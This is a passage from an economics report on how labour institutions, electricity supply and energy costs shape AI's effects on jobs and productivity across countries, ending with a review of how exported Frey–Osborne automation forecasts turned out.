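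Collective bargaining can raise wages, which gives employers more reason to save labour. But unions and works councils (elected staff bodies that German employers, for example, must consult about major changes) may secure shorter hours or retraining instead of job cuts. They may also secure workers a share of the gain as higher pay. Without bargaining, a worker whose output rises can expect a raise mainly if another employer would pay her more. Minimum wages also give employers more reason to automate, though many of the jobs they affect are manual ones that chatbots can't do.

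Licensing reserves certain work for qualified people. In England, for example, a solicitor can use AI to prepare a lawsuit faster, but a software company can't conduct one for a client unless it is authorised. Licensing may therefore protect jobs more than it limits productivity in them.

### Robots in the United States and Germany

Industrial robots are the best-studied comparison for AI. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) studied 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. They estimated each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and how quickly those industries had adopted robots in several European countries. Using European adoption makes it less likely that a local slump explains both the robots and the job losses. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a paper on AI in developing economies, cites their main result that one more robot per thousand workers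 lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

If 60% of people have jobs, a thousand workers belong to a population of about 1,670, so a 0.2-point fall in the share of people with jobs is a loss of 3.3 jobs per robot. This national figure allows for benefits to other areas, such as cheaper goods. Comparing areas directly gives a loss of about six jobs per robot.

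In a 2021 study, Dauth and colleagues applied much the same method to German local labour markets between 1994 and 2014. In an early version, they estimated that each robot eliminated about two manufacturing jobs. Business services gained enough jobs to offset this loss, so total local employment did not change. Comparable local estimates therefore show a net loss of about six jobs per robot in the United States and none in Germany.

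The German team also followed individual workers and found that those in industries with many robots were no more likely than others to lose their jobs. Many changed occupation but stayed with the same employer. Manufacturing employment fell entirely because firms hired fewer young people. Productivity rose, but the share of income going to workers fell, so Germany's institutions kept people in work but did not raise their pay in line with productivity.

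Germany's industries, as well as its institutions, could explain the difference. German carmakers export much of what they build, so cheaper production can win them customers abroad, and German firms also make robots. Exports and robot-making should have added jobs in manufacturing first, but manufacturing lost jobs. Exports could still have added jobs elsewhere if growing manufacturers bought more engineering, software and consulting from other firms.

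Labour institutions better explain who bore the loss. Dismissal law and works councils protect people who already have a job, which fits with older workers staying secure while young ones had fewer openings. These institutions don't explain why business services grew. Both studies compare areas within one country, where the same national labour law applies, so neither can measure that law's effect. A better test would compare German plants with and without works councils, separately for exporters and for firms that sell at home.

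### Young workers on American payrolls

The most closely watched evidence on generative AI comes from ADP, an American payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) track between 3.5 and 5 million employees each month, with data through June 2026 in their August 2026 update. They rank occupations by exposure to AI, mainly using the GPT-4 version of the Eloundou scores.

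Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by about 11% since November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. In the other three fifths it has grown by about 10%. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). In July 2025 the gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample grew by 6%, and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

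The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring, and little of it from dismissals or resignations. German manufacturers adjusted to robots in the same way, but most American employers can dismiss staff easily, so strict dismissal law is evidently not necessary for the adjustment to fall on young applicants. One possible reason, based on the formula above, is that the reductions so far are small enough for firms to achieve through turnover.

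Brynjolfsson and colleagues present the 19% as a description, not an estimate of what AI caused. The gap narrows when they compare occupations with similar levels of education, and it is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. Some of it also reflects trends that began before ChatGPT. But the losses are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it for assistance. High interest rates or a decline in remote work would not obviously produce that pattern.

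The evidence on American pay is mixed. Base pay in the ADP records has not adjusted, and *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) reports no decline in advertised wages. But IESE (2025), a Spanish business school, reports that wages have been falling in the most exposed American industries, especially for junior staff. It used official wage statistics and a database of workers' careers instead of payrolls.

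### Two Danish answers

Denmark has detailed registers of every worker's job and pay, which researchers can link to surveys of AI use. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and teachers, at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. They compared changes in earnings and hours between chatbot users and non-users, and between workplaces that did and didn't encourage chatbot use.

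One study found no effect on earnings or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's release, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other tasks at work. Users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation. Those who had changed saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but they were too few to affect the average.

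Humlum and Vestergaard also found that employment of young workers fell in exposed occupations, as it did in the United States. But it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. If the same is true in the United States, much of the 19% gap may have causes other than firms' own use of AI.

Hiring and firing cost about as little in Denmark as in the United States, so these costs don't explain the absence of Danish job losses. Denmark differs more in the strength of its unions, but earnings did not respond to AI in any of the 11 occupations, including those where employers set pay flexibly, so bargaining doesn't explain the lack of a response either.

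*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a later paper from Denmark's central bank, reached a different answer under the same institutions. It compared firms that first reported using AI in 2023 with similar firms that reported no AI use, measuring how far employment at each firm fell short of its 2021 and 2022 trend. Adopters' employment was 6% below trend after two years and 11% below by late 2025. Adopters hired fewer people but did not lay off more, and wages did not respond. Their employment fell 25% below trend in occupations exposed to AI, compared with 7% in other occupations.

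The later end date explains only part of the contrast, because a 6% shortfall had already appeared around the time Humlum and Vestergaard's data end. The two teams also define adoption differently. Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers whether their employer encouraged chatbots, while Bonin and colleagues used firms' answers to an official survey, which identifies early adopters. The whole shortfall came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff, which ended up about 15% below trend. Larger adopters stayed on trend, so a sample dominated by large workplaces could miss the shortfall. Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused it, since a firm may adopt AI as part of a wider plan to employ fewer people.

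If the result for small firms did carry over to other countries, a country with many small firms could lose more jobs to AI than the United States while gaining less output. In the invented small-firm economy described earlier, about 15% of workers are in AI-using firms with fewer than 100 employees, compared with 7% in the United States. A 15% shortfall in employment at those firms would lower total employment by 2.2% in the small-firm economy and 1.1% in the United States. Based on the European estimates of productivity by firm size, the small-firm economy's gain was less than half the American one.

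### Forty-one countries

Researchers can't measure how much labour institutions matter from a single country's data, because nearly all firms there face the same ones. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) analyses 1.25 billion job advertisements and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. The paper classes firms as AI adopters if they advertise jobs that involve using generative AI.

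Their model divides the effect of adoption into two parts:

**change in demand for a type of worker = firm-wide productivity effect + effect of changes in that type's tasks**

AI lowers a firm's costs, so the firm can sell more and needs more workers of every type. AI also takes over some tasks and creates others, which affects each type differently. According to Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026), senior employment at adopting companies rose by 6.7% over five years and junior employment fell by 3%. Lower costs affect both groups equally, so the 9.7-point difference must come from changes in tasks. If lower costs raised employment in both groups by 3%, for example, changes in tasks would have added 3.7 points to senior employment growth and taken 6 points off junior employment growth.

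Chandar and Klein Teeselink find suggestive evidence of a modest positive firm-wide effect. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues found a similar balance in American firms. Demand fell for exposed tasks, but growth at adopting firms offset most of the job losses. Losses were also smaller in occupations where AI affected only a few tasks, since workers could put more effort into the rest.

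Institutions could change how AI affects jobs and wages. Rules that stop a firm from winning customers would reduce the productivity effect, and dismissal law would delay firms' response to changes in tasks.

Successful firms may adopt AI and hire senior staff at the same time without one causing the other. To address this, the researchers compared foreign affiliates of companies that adopt AI with similar affiliates of other companies. A parent group's decision to adopt AI presumably depends less on conditions in the affiliate's market than the affiliate's own decision would. The junior share of the workforce fell at the adopters' affiliates, by 1.9 percentage points according to Business Standard, mostly because senior employment grew.

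The shift towards senior staff appeared in countries with very different labour laws, including Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Britain. Job losses among junior staff were "somewhat deeper in richer and more digitized economies", but this does not show the effect of labour law, because rich countries include both strict and lenient regimes. The study's design may also understate the influence of institutions, because multinationals often apply the same staffing policies in every country.

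### Comparing like with like

The employment studies differ in almost every respect that could affect their results.

| Study | Data end | Who counts as young or junior | What the study compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, United States | June 2026 | Ages 22–25 | More and less exposed occupations |
| Humlum and Vestergaard, Denmark | December 2024 | Early-career workers in exposed occupations | Workplaces that do and don't encourage chatbots |
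| Bonin and colleagues, Denmark | Late 2025 | All staff, with separate results for the young | Firms that adopted AI in 2023 and non-adopters |
| Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 41 countries | March 2026 | Junior positions | Affiliates of adopting and other companies |

A 30-year-old in a first job may count as junior by position but not by age. The choice between comparing occupations and comparing firms matters even more. If firms that don't use AI lose orders to those that do, or stop hiring because they expect to adopt it soon, exposed occupations will shrink at both kinds of firm. Comparing occupations will detect that decline, but comparing adopters with non-adopters will miss it. The American estimate of 19% and the Danish estimate of zero can therefore both be correct, and the gap between them doesn't measure how the countries differ.

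*Across the Atlantic* (Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of these problems by applying one method to large firms in the United States and the European Union, with data to October 2025. In both places, early-career employment fell after 2022, and it fell more in occupation groups with greater exposure to AI. After the researchers allowed for events that affected a whole firm, the declines were similar in size.

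Dismissal law is stricter in most of the EU than in the United States, so this is the best evidence so far that dismissal law has not changed AI's effect on entry-level jobs very much. That is to be expected while firms adjust by hiring less. The evidence doesn't show what would happen if AI let firms manage with 40% fewer staff. American firms could then shrink at once, while many European firms would have to wait or pay to do so. The sample also leaves out the small firms where Bonin and colleagues found the whole Danish shortfall.

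### What regulation might cost Europe

Institutions could also affect productivity. *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe* (Misch, Park and colleagues, 2025), an IMF study of 31 countries, uses Acemoglu's formula, as the OECD's G7 model does. It weights American exposure scores by each country's industries, occupations and wages. Acemoglu assumed that using AI is worthwhile for 23% of exposed tasks, but the study uses an average of 18% for Europe because European wages are lower.

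The preferred estimate is a TFP gain of about 1.1% over five years. Luxembourg gains about 2%, more than four times as much as Romania. Across the 44 scenarios, Norway's gain ranges from close to zero in the most cautious to 5.1% in the most optimistic. Differences in adoption explain most of the variation between countries. The mix of industries is the second-largest factor, and the mix of occupations within each industry hardly matters.

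Misch and colleagues assume that adoption rises with wages, which were the most reliable predictor of past AI use across European countries and industries. If so, unions and minimum wages that raise pay would speed up adoption and increase the productivity gain, contrary to the usual view that they hold Europe back. But wages should matter less as AI gets cheaper. When the researchers instead applied Acemoglu's exposure and adoption figures to every country, Luxembourg's gain was only about twice Romania's (roughly 1% against 0.5%).

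They then estimated the cost of three kinds of regulation by assuming that each halves AI exposure in the work it covers.

| Regulation | Work affected | Reduction in Europe's gain |
|---|---|---|
| National licensing and training rules | Regulated occupations | About 15% |
| EU AI Act | "High-risk" uses, and harder tasks that may need the most powerful models | About 15% |
| Data privacy law | Information and communication, finance, health and social work | 10% |
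| All three | | Well over 30% |

The assumption that licensing halves AI use in regulated occupations was chosen as a midpoint between no effect and a complete ban. If halving AI use there lowers the gain by 15%, those occupations must account for about 30% of the gain. If licensing reduced their AI use by a fifth instead, the gain would fall by 6%. Even the combined reduction amounts to only about 0.4 percentage points of output over five years, and this figure excludes the rules' benefits for safety or privacy.

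Applying the same reduction to every licensed occupation is also questionable, because a law that requires a doctor to make the diagnosis doesn't stop the doctor from using AI to write up the notes. None of the three categories includes dismissal law or collective bargaining, so the "over 30%" figure is not an estimate of the effect of Europe's labour institutions. In *How Europe Can Capture the AI Growth Dividend* (2025), the same economists (Misch, Park and colleagues) argue that larger gains depend on a deeper single market as well as on flexible regulation.

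### Could protection improve the use of AI?

Some economists argue that job protection can raise productivity. An employer who can't easily replace staff has more reason to train them, and can expect them to stay long enough to repay the cost. Employees who feel secure also have less reason to hide that AI has halved the time a task takes. On this view, a country with strict job protection might adopt AI more slowly but use it better.

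Training is associated with more use of AI and larger gains from it. Humlum and Vestergaard found that where Danish employers neither encouraged chatbots nor provided tools or training, about 40% of workers had used one at work and 7% used one daily. Where employers did all three, 93% had used one and 28% did so daily, and 19% of workers reported saving more than an hour a day. Employers who are keen on AI may attract workers who are too, so training probably doesn't explain the whole difference. In the European evidence described earlier, exposed workers were also more likely to use AI in countries with more training, and firms that invested in training had larger productivity gains.

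The weakest part of this argument is the claim that job protection leads employers to train their workers. Danish employers provide training even though they can dismiss people cheaply, so training does not depend on strict dismissal law. The German robot study fits the argument better, since many workers moved to new occupations with the same employer, but those firms also hired fewer young people. Employers train only the people they employ, so if AI mainly reduces the number of first jobs, stronger protection for existing staff could help firms use AI better and still leave more young people without jobs.

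## Electricity supply and energy costs

Power cuts can keep workers from using AI, and so prevent employers from saving any time with it. Discussions of AI and energy often mix this problem with the questions of whether a country's grid can supply large data centres and whether those data centres raise electricity prices for other users. Offices may have reliable power even where the grid has no spare capacity for a data centre, and countries with daily power cuts may still buy AI from abroad.

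### Power at the workplace

Less than half the population of low-income countries had electricity in 2023, according to the World Bank, while almost everyone in richer countries had it. About three-quarters of firms in sub-Saharan Africa report power cuts, compared with half in South Asia and in Latin America and the Caribbean. These shares don't show how long the cuts last.

Short power cuts probably disrupt AI use less than most other production, because phones and laptops have batteries. If the power fails for two hours a day, a laptop that draws 50 watts needs only 0.1 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to cover the gap, which would cost 10 cents a day from a small generator at an assumed $1 per kWh. The internet connection also has to stay up. The World Bank reports that telecoms and power companies in Zambia have developed an AI system that keeps the mobile network running longer during cuts by giving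 priority to essential functions. Where cuts last for days, or there is no supply at all, a firm must buy its own generator or solar panels, another fixed cost that burdens small firms most.

Nobody has isolated how much AI use is lost to unreliable electricity. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* (October 2026) lists it among the obstacles in South Asia, along with slow broadband and low adult literacy. These obstacles often occur in the same places.

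Estimates adjusted for local tasks or internet access already include part of the effect of lacking electricity, since workers without power are unlikely to use e-mail or be online. As with missing computers, a separate deduction for electricity would count some of the effect twice.

### Importing AI over the internet

An AI model doesn't have to run in the country where people use it. The computing and most of the electricity use take place in a data centre that may be on another continent. A question and answer of a few hundred words each amount to a few kilobytes, which any working internet connection can carry.

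People can use AI in countries with little computing capacity of their own. Sub-Saharan Africa has 18% of the world's people but 0.6% of its data-centre capacity, and only 5% of the region's data centres are ready for AI. Small-business owners in Kenya could still consult a GPT-4-based adviser over WhatsApp, and support agents in the Philippines worked with an American company's assistant. The World Bank credits cloud services with making powerful AI tools cheaper and more widely available, and thinks the technology itself is no longer the biggest bottleneck.

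Importing also spares a country's grid. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, a database of published estimates of AI's energy use, gives a simple conversion:

**average power = users × energy per user per day ÷ 24 hours**

Suppose ten million office workers each ask AI 30 short questions a day, 10 that need longer reasoning and 5 about long documents. On Bahi's figures, each worker's questions use 72 watt-hours a day, for a total average draw of 30 megawatts. If each worker instead asks 20 short questions and delegates 10 tasks to AI agents, the average draw is about 630 megawatts, almost two-thirds of the output of a large nuclear reactor. Neither figure includes the electricity used to train the models or keep spare machines ready.

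Countries still have good reasons to want data centres. If the law requires hospital, bank or government records to stay in the country, a model running abroad can't process them. Such rules could affect a lot of the work exposed to AI, because the World Bank finds that public administration has more tasks suited to generative AI than other sectors, particularly in poorer countries. Data centres also bring investment, and local computing can help domestic firms adapt AI to local languages and needs.

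The other concern is dependence on foreign suppliers, which can raise their prices or be ordered by a foreign government to stop serving a country. Domestic data centres offer only partial protection, since most countries would still have to import the chips and obtain a model to run on them. The share of notable new models that developers release openly has been falling since 2020, according to the World Bank.

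For most office work, a country's data-centre capacity is a poor predictor of how much AI its workers can use. Capacity does matter for work that must stay inside the country, and for the investment and bargaining power that data centres bring.

### A day's electricity and a day's wage

Bahi's central estimates are 0.34 Wh for a short chatbot answer (range 0.16 to 0.99), 4.7 Wh for a reasoning answer, and 150 Wh for a task delegated to an agent (60 to 290). Agents use more because they call the model many times and reprocess a growing amount of text. A developer who works with agents all day uses about 2,150 Wh, or 5,900 Wh at the top of the range.

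The table prices three patterns of use at two assumed tariffs, $0.05 per kWh for a country with cheap electricity and $0.40 for one with expensive electricity. Bahi uses $0.168 for American homes. The wages are for an eight-hour day at $1.50 and $30 an hour, the clerks' rates in the earlier invoice example.

| Daily use | Electricity | Cost at $0.05 | Cost at $0.40 | Difference, as share of a $12 day's wage | Difference, as share of a $240 day's wage |
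|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 short answers, 10 reasoning answers, 5 long documents | 72 Wh | 0.4 cents | 2.9 cents | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| 20 short answers, 10 agent tasks | 1,510 Wh | 7.6 cents | 60 cents | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Developer using agents all day, high estimate | 5,900 Wh | 30 cents | $2.36 | 17% | 0.9% |

For chat, electricity prices are irrelevant at either wage. The worker's own laptop, at 50 watts for eight hours, uses more than five times as much power as the AI. For agents the answer depends on how much time they save. The saving that just covers the electricity is

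**minutes = 60 × kWh per task × tariff ÷ hourly wage**

To cover its electricity cost, a 150 Wh agent task must save a clerk paid $1.50 an hour 18 seconds at the low tariff and 2.4 minutes at the high one. For a clerk paid $30 an hour, the times are about one second and seven seconds. Differences in electricity prices can therefore change which tasks are worthwhile only where an agent runs for a long time to save a low-paid worker a minute or two. The invoice task, which saves five minutes, is worthwhile at both tariffs if electricity is the only cost.

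The agent figures are much less certain than the chat figures. They come from two people's usage logs, and no AI company discloses how much energy a model uses to reread text it has already processed. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analyses ten weeks of one engineer's work with a coding agent, covering 752 tasks. Its method puts the electricity used at about 250 kWh, an average of 332 Wh per task. A widely used calculator that ignores rereading puts it at about 10 kWh, or 13 Wh per task. At 332 Wh and the high tariff, the low-paid clerk would have to save 5.3 minutes to cover the electricity cost, and the invoice task would narrowly miss that threshold. Nobody has checked either method against metered electricity for such long texts.

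Even these differences arise only if the model runs on local power. If a firm where electricity is expensive uses a data centre where it is cheap, it pays the higher tariff only for its own equipment. The energy needed for a given task has also been falling at least tenfold a year, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a 2026 International Energy Agency analysis, though people keep giving AI longer tasks.

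### Grid limits on data centres

The IEA's November 2026 outlook projects that the world's data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, double the current level (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). Earlier in the year, the IEA had projected 950 terawatt-hours, about 3% of global demand. The IEA kept that earlier forecast close to the previous year's despite a surge in investment, because shortages of grid connections, electrical equipment and chips limit how fast companies can build.

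Data centres can overwhelm a local grid even if they use only a small share of the world's electricity. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that 93 large AI sites have a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts, roughly Britain's peak demand. Companies won't build every planned data centre, but *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (Eastmoney, 2026), a Chinese news report on the International Energy Agency's outlook, reports that if they did, the data centres in some of the main growth markets would need more power than the market's current peak demand.

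More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including wind and solar farms, batteries and data centres, are waiting for grid connections worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The IEA estimates that better grid technology and more flexible connection rules could make room for up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects. For example, a data centre that agrees to use less power at peak times needs less new capacity to supply it. Some American developers are building their own gas plants instead of waiting for a connection, but to get a reliable supply they must install 30% to 70% more capacity than they need, and gas turbines are scarce.

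These limits influence where companies invest. The World Bank names Brazil and Malaysia as emerging favourites for large data centres. It cites South Africa's rolling power cuts and Vietnam's 2023 shortages as examples of problems that can deter investors. They needn't stop a South African accountant from using a model that runs elsewhere. But if limited grid connections in the main host countries hold back the world's supply of computing, importers will also pay more or wait longer, even if their own grids are reliable.

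### Higher prices for other industries

The best-known estimate of AI's effect on electricity prices comes from the International Monetary Fund's *Power Hungry* (Bogmans, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025), which uses a multi-country economic model to follow data-centre growth to 2030. The model projects manageable increases in energy prices overall, but American electricity prices could rise by 8.6% if renewable energy grows slowly and the country builds few new transmission lines.

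The 8.6% can't be assumed to hold in other countries, because the effect depends on how much spare capacity a grid has. Suppose a grid costs $100 million a year to run and delivers a billion kWh, or 10 cents per kWh. A data centre then adds a quarter to demand. If the existing lines can carry it, the cost falls to 8 cents per kWh. If the utility has to spend another $50 million a year on new lines, the cost rises to 12 cents. The IEA concludes that data centres don't necessarily raise prices, though their size and speed of construction make a mismatch more likely.

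Regulators also decide who pays. The World Bank points out that if a utility offers a data centre a discount, it must recover the difference from other customers. Households and factories may also pay for lines that the utility built mainly for the data centre.

A rise in electricity prices hurts some industries far more than others. If electricity makes up 30% of an aluminium smelter's costs, an 8.6% price rise increases its total costs by 2.6%. The same rise adds 0.04% to the costs of a consulting firm that spends 0.5% of its costs on electricity. The smelter sells at a world price and can't pass the increase on, so if its profit margin was 5%, it loses about half its profit.

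The same arithmetic applies to whole economies. Suppose electricity is 10% of costs in heavy industry and 2% elsewhere. Electricity then makes up 3.6% of costs in an economy with 20% of its output in heavy industry, and 2.4% in one with 5%. The 8.6% rise would increase total costs by 0.31% in the first economy and 0.21% in the second. Economies with more manufacturing also tend to gain less from current AI.

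The costs and gains of AI can fall in different countries. If a manufacturing country hosts data centres that serve foreign banks, its factories may pay more for power while the productivity gain appears in the banks' home countries. The host earns tax and export income, but this may not be enough to compensate the factories. A service economy that imports its AI avoids adding the data centres' demand to its own grid.

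Factories may recover some of the loss by using AI to improve how their plants run. The IEA estimates that this could reduce energy costs in energy-intensive industries by 3 to 10 percentage points. Today's high energy bills are not good evidence of AI's effect. The war in the Middle East pushed gas prices in Asia and Europe to their highest since 2022–23, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*.

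### Adding energy to the estimates

The main exposure scores (Felten's, Eloundou's and the ILO's) have no term for energy, and neither do the formulas that Acemoglu, the OECD and the IMF use to turn exposure into productivity. A few estimates include electricity indirectly. The IMF's preparedness index covers digital infrastructure. The *Global Automation Atlas* used a language model to assess what ordinary workplaces could automate, and those assessments may reflect power cuts.

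Using productivity analysis from the OECD, including work by Filippucci and colleagues, the IEA estimated that faster growth due to AI would raise global energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035. This estimate covers the effect of productivity on energy use and does not deduct the cost of energy from productivity.

A simple version of the missing term would be

**net gain = gross gain × share of working time with power − electricity's share of costs × rise in its price**

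Suppose AI would raise output by 1% in the manufacturing economy above and by 1.5% in the service economy, before any energy costs. The manufacturing economy has power for only 98% of working time, which reduces its gain to 0.98%. It also hosts enough data centres to raise its electricity prices by 8.6%, which takes off another 0.31 percentage points and leaves a net gain of 0.67%. The service economy has reliable power, imports its AI and sees no price rise, so it keeps the full 1.5%. Its gain is then 2.2 times the manufacturing economy's, instead of 1.5 times.

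The price term is an upper limit on the cost to the economy as a whole, because where higher prices only increase the profits of domestic power companies, the money moves between industries but stays in the country. If the gross gain already deducts what firms pay for AI, the electricity that AI uses needs no separate term, because the AI supplier's price includes its cost.

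## How exported forecasts of job automation turned out

Most estimates of generative AI's effects are too recent to check against years of employment data, but a forecast from 2013 is old enough. In it, two Oxford researchers estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of computerisation. Over the next three years, economists applied the scores behind that figure to Europe, Asia, Africa and Latin America, usually by reweighting them.

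### Where the 47% came from

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, began by labelling 70 occupations with a group of machine-learning researchers, choosing only occupations about which they felt confident. They read the O\*NET description of each one and labelled it 1 if they judged that the latest computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not.

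Frey and Osborne then took nine O\*NET ratings of things they expected to be difficult for machines. Some concern perception and handling, such as finger dexterity and work in cramped spaces. Others concern creativity, such as originality, or social skills, such as negotiation and caring for others. They used the 70 labels to train a statistical model that estimated the probability of automation for each of 702 occupations from these ratings. They counted everyone in an occupation above 0.7 as high risk, which came to 47% of the workers they covered, or about 65 million people. Another 19% were in occupations between 0.3 and 0.7, and 33% were below that.

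As a check, they trained the model on half of the labels and had it predict the rest. It scored 0.89 on a measure where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The model could therefore predict the researchers' judgments well from the nine ratings, but those judgments could still have been wrong.

Frey and Osborne wrote that they did not try to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated. Their 47% covered jobs that machines could do "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They left out wages, regulation and public resistance, and noted that firms with access to cheap labour may not adopt labour-saving inventions. But readers had some reason to take the 47% for a forecast, because Frey and Osborne also described most transport and logistics workers, and the bulk of office support staff, as "likely to be substituted by computer capital".

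### The same scores abroad

In *The computerisation of European jobs* (2014), published by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, Bowles converted the American occupation codes to ISCO and applied the scores unchanged to employment in 28 EU countries. Bruegel's *Chart of the Week* (2014) reported the result, that 54% of EU jobs were at risk. Romania Insider's *Computerization could affect almost 62% of jobs in Romania* (2014) gave national figures ranging from 46.69% in Sweden to 61.93% in Romania.

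The World Bank's *World Development Report 2016* extended the exercise to about 40 economies, most of them developing. It concluded that, from a purely technological standpoint, two-thirds of jobs in developing countries could be susceptible to automation in the coming decades.

The widely quoted figures of 69% for India and 77% for China appeared in *Technology at Work v2.0* (Frey, Osborne and colleagues, 2016), a report from the bank Citi and the Oxford Martin School. Frey and colleagues took them from the World Bank, along with 85% for Ethiopia and an average of 57% for the OECD, so they are not a separate estimate. In *Technology at Work v4.0*, Frey (2019) described the OECD average as "including India at 69% and China at 77%", although neither country is a member.

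For South-East Asia, Chang and Huynh's *ASEAN in Transformation* (ILO, 2016) gave a figure of 56% across Cambodia, Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam. UN News' *As robotics advance in South-East Asia, investment needed to build skilled workforce* (2016) describes this as a share of salaried employment, but The ASEAN Magazine's *Technology, a Boon for the ASEAN Workforce?* describes it as a share of all jobs, which is almost certainly right. IBTimes UK's *Millions of south-east Asian jobs could be taken over by robots* puts the number of workers at 137 million, which implies a total of about 245 million. That is far too many for employees alone, since recent ILO figures imply that only about 350 million people work in all of South-East Asia, including the self-employed.

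### One label for two statistics

These percentages don't all measure the same thing. The American 47% is the share of workers in occupations whose probability of automation is above a cut-off. The World Bank describes its figures as Frey and Osborne's probabilities "weighted by employment", which suggests they are averages, but Frey and colleagues label them as the share of employment at "high risk". Bruegel calls its result an "overall index", so it may be an average too.

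A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the workers in each of Frey and Osborne's three bands had the probability in the middle of the band, the American average would be

**0.47 × 0.85 + 0.19 × 0.5 + 0.33 × 0.15 ≈ 0.54**

The apparent ten-point gap between the United States (47%) and the OECD (57%) could therefore come mostly from comparing a share with an average.

The difference between the two statistics may also explain why the World Bank's figure for Thailand is 72% and the ILO's is 44%, although both are based on the same American scores. If the 44% of workers at high risk had an average automation probability of 90%, the rest would need to average 58% to bring the national average to 72%. Differences in crosswalks and labour surveys may have contributed as well.

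### An adjustment for slow adoption

The World Bank also published lower figures that allowed for how long earlier technologies had taken to reach each country. It argued that low wages would slow automation too, but said it had based the adjustment only on adoption lags. The adjusted figures appear alongside the unadjusted ones in a chart that Brookings (2017) reprinted. Frey and colleagues apparently used the unadjusted figures, although they explained that cheap labour made much of the automation uneconomic for the time being.

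The World Bank's adjustment for lags probably did not go far enough, because it postponed automation in poor countries without allowing for the possibility that automation would never become as common there. The lags came from research by Comin and Mestieri, which found that new technologies now reach poor countries much sooner than they once did, but that the gap in how widely people use them has grown. According to Frey and colleagues, steam and motor ships took 131 years to spread from Britain to Indonesia, while computers took 11 years from the United States to Vietnam. Yet differences in how widely countries use technologies account for 82% of the increase in the income gap between Western and other countries since 1820.

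### Scoring jobs instead of occupations

The scores had a larger problem even in the country they were made for. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The risk of automation for jobs in OECD countries*, objected that Frey and Osborne treated whole occupations as automatable, although many high-risk occupations include a substantial share of tasks that are hard to automate. Frey and Osborne had acknowledged that their method missed such differences within occupations.

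An invented example with two occupations of 100 workers each shows how this can inflate the share of jobs at high risk.

| | Scores of individual jobs | Average score | High risk, by occupation | High risk, by job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record clerks | 40 at 0.95, 60 at 0.60 | 0.74 | 100 | 40 |
| Sales agents | 20 at 0.90, 80 at 0.30 | 0.42 | 0 | 20 |
| **Share of all workers** | | | **50%** | **30%** |

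The clerks' average is just above the 0.7 cut-off, so all 100 count as high risk, including 60 whose own jobs are below it. The same method misses 20 sales agents whose own jobs are above it, so averaging can also understate the risk. Averaging overstates the total when it wrongly counts more people as high risk than it misses, as it does here.

Arntz and colleagues used PIAAC to score individual jobs. They estimated how the Frey and Osborne scores varied with American workers' own tasks and characteristics, then used the results to predict a score for each worker in 21 OECD countries. They classified only about 9% of jobs as high risk.

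That figure may be too low because survey answers explain only some of the differences between jobs, which makes predicted scores cluster more closely around the average than the original scores do. If the predictions kept half of each job's distance from an average of 0.54, only jobs with an original score above 0.86 would pass the 0.7 cut-off. The method also relies on Frey and Osborne's opinion of what machines can do, so it can't correct any mistakes in that opinion.

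In a similar exercise for the OECD in 2018, Nedelkoska and Quintini put 14% of jobs at high risk on average and 10% in the United States, as Hyee reports in an OECD publication. They expected another third of jobs to change significantly, according to Broecke, also writing for the OECD. The estimate for the United States had fallen from 47% to 10%, so most of the correction concerned how researchers scored jobs. Economists who applied the original scores to other countries therefore carried over the scoring error.

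Scoring individual jobs also widened the relative gap between countries. Romania's figure in the Bruegel estimates was only 1.3 times Sweden's, while Nedelkoska and Quintini's estimates range from 6.5% in Norway to 34.6% in Slovakia, more than five times as high. The two ranges cover different countries, but part of the contrast is expected, because countries with fairly similar average scores can differ several-fold in their share of jobs above a high cut-off.

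### Employment from 2012 to 2019

Georgieff and Milanez, in *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), checked the Nedelkoska and Quintini scores against later employment in the United States and 20 European countries. The OECD's brief on the study (2021) reports that employment grew in all 21 countries between 2012 and 2019, by an average of 8.4%, ranging from 3.3% in Finland to 23.5% in Ireland. Part of this growth was recovery from the financial crisis.

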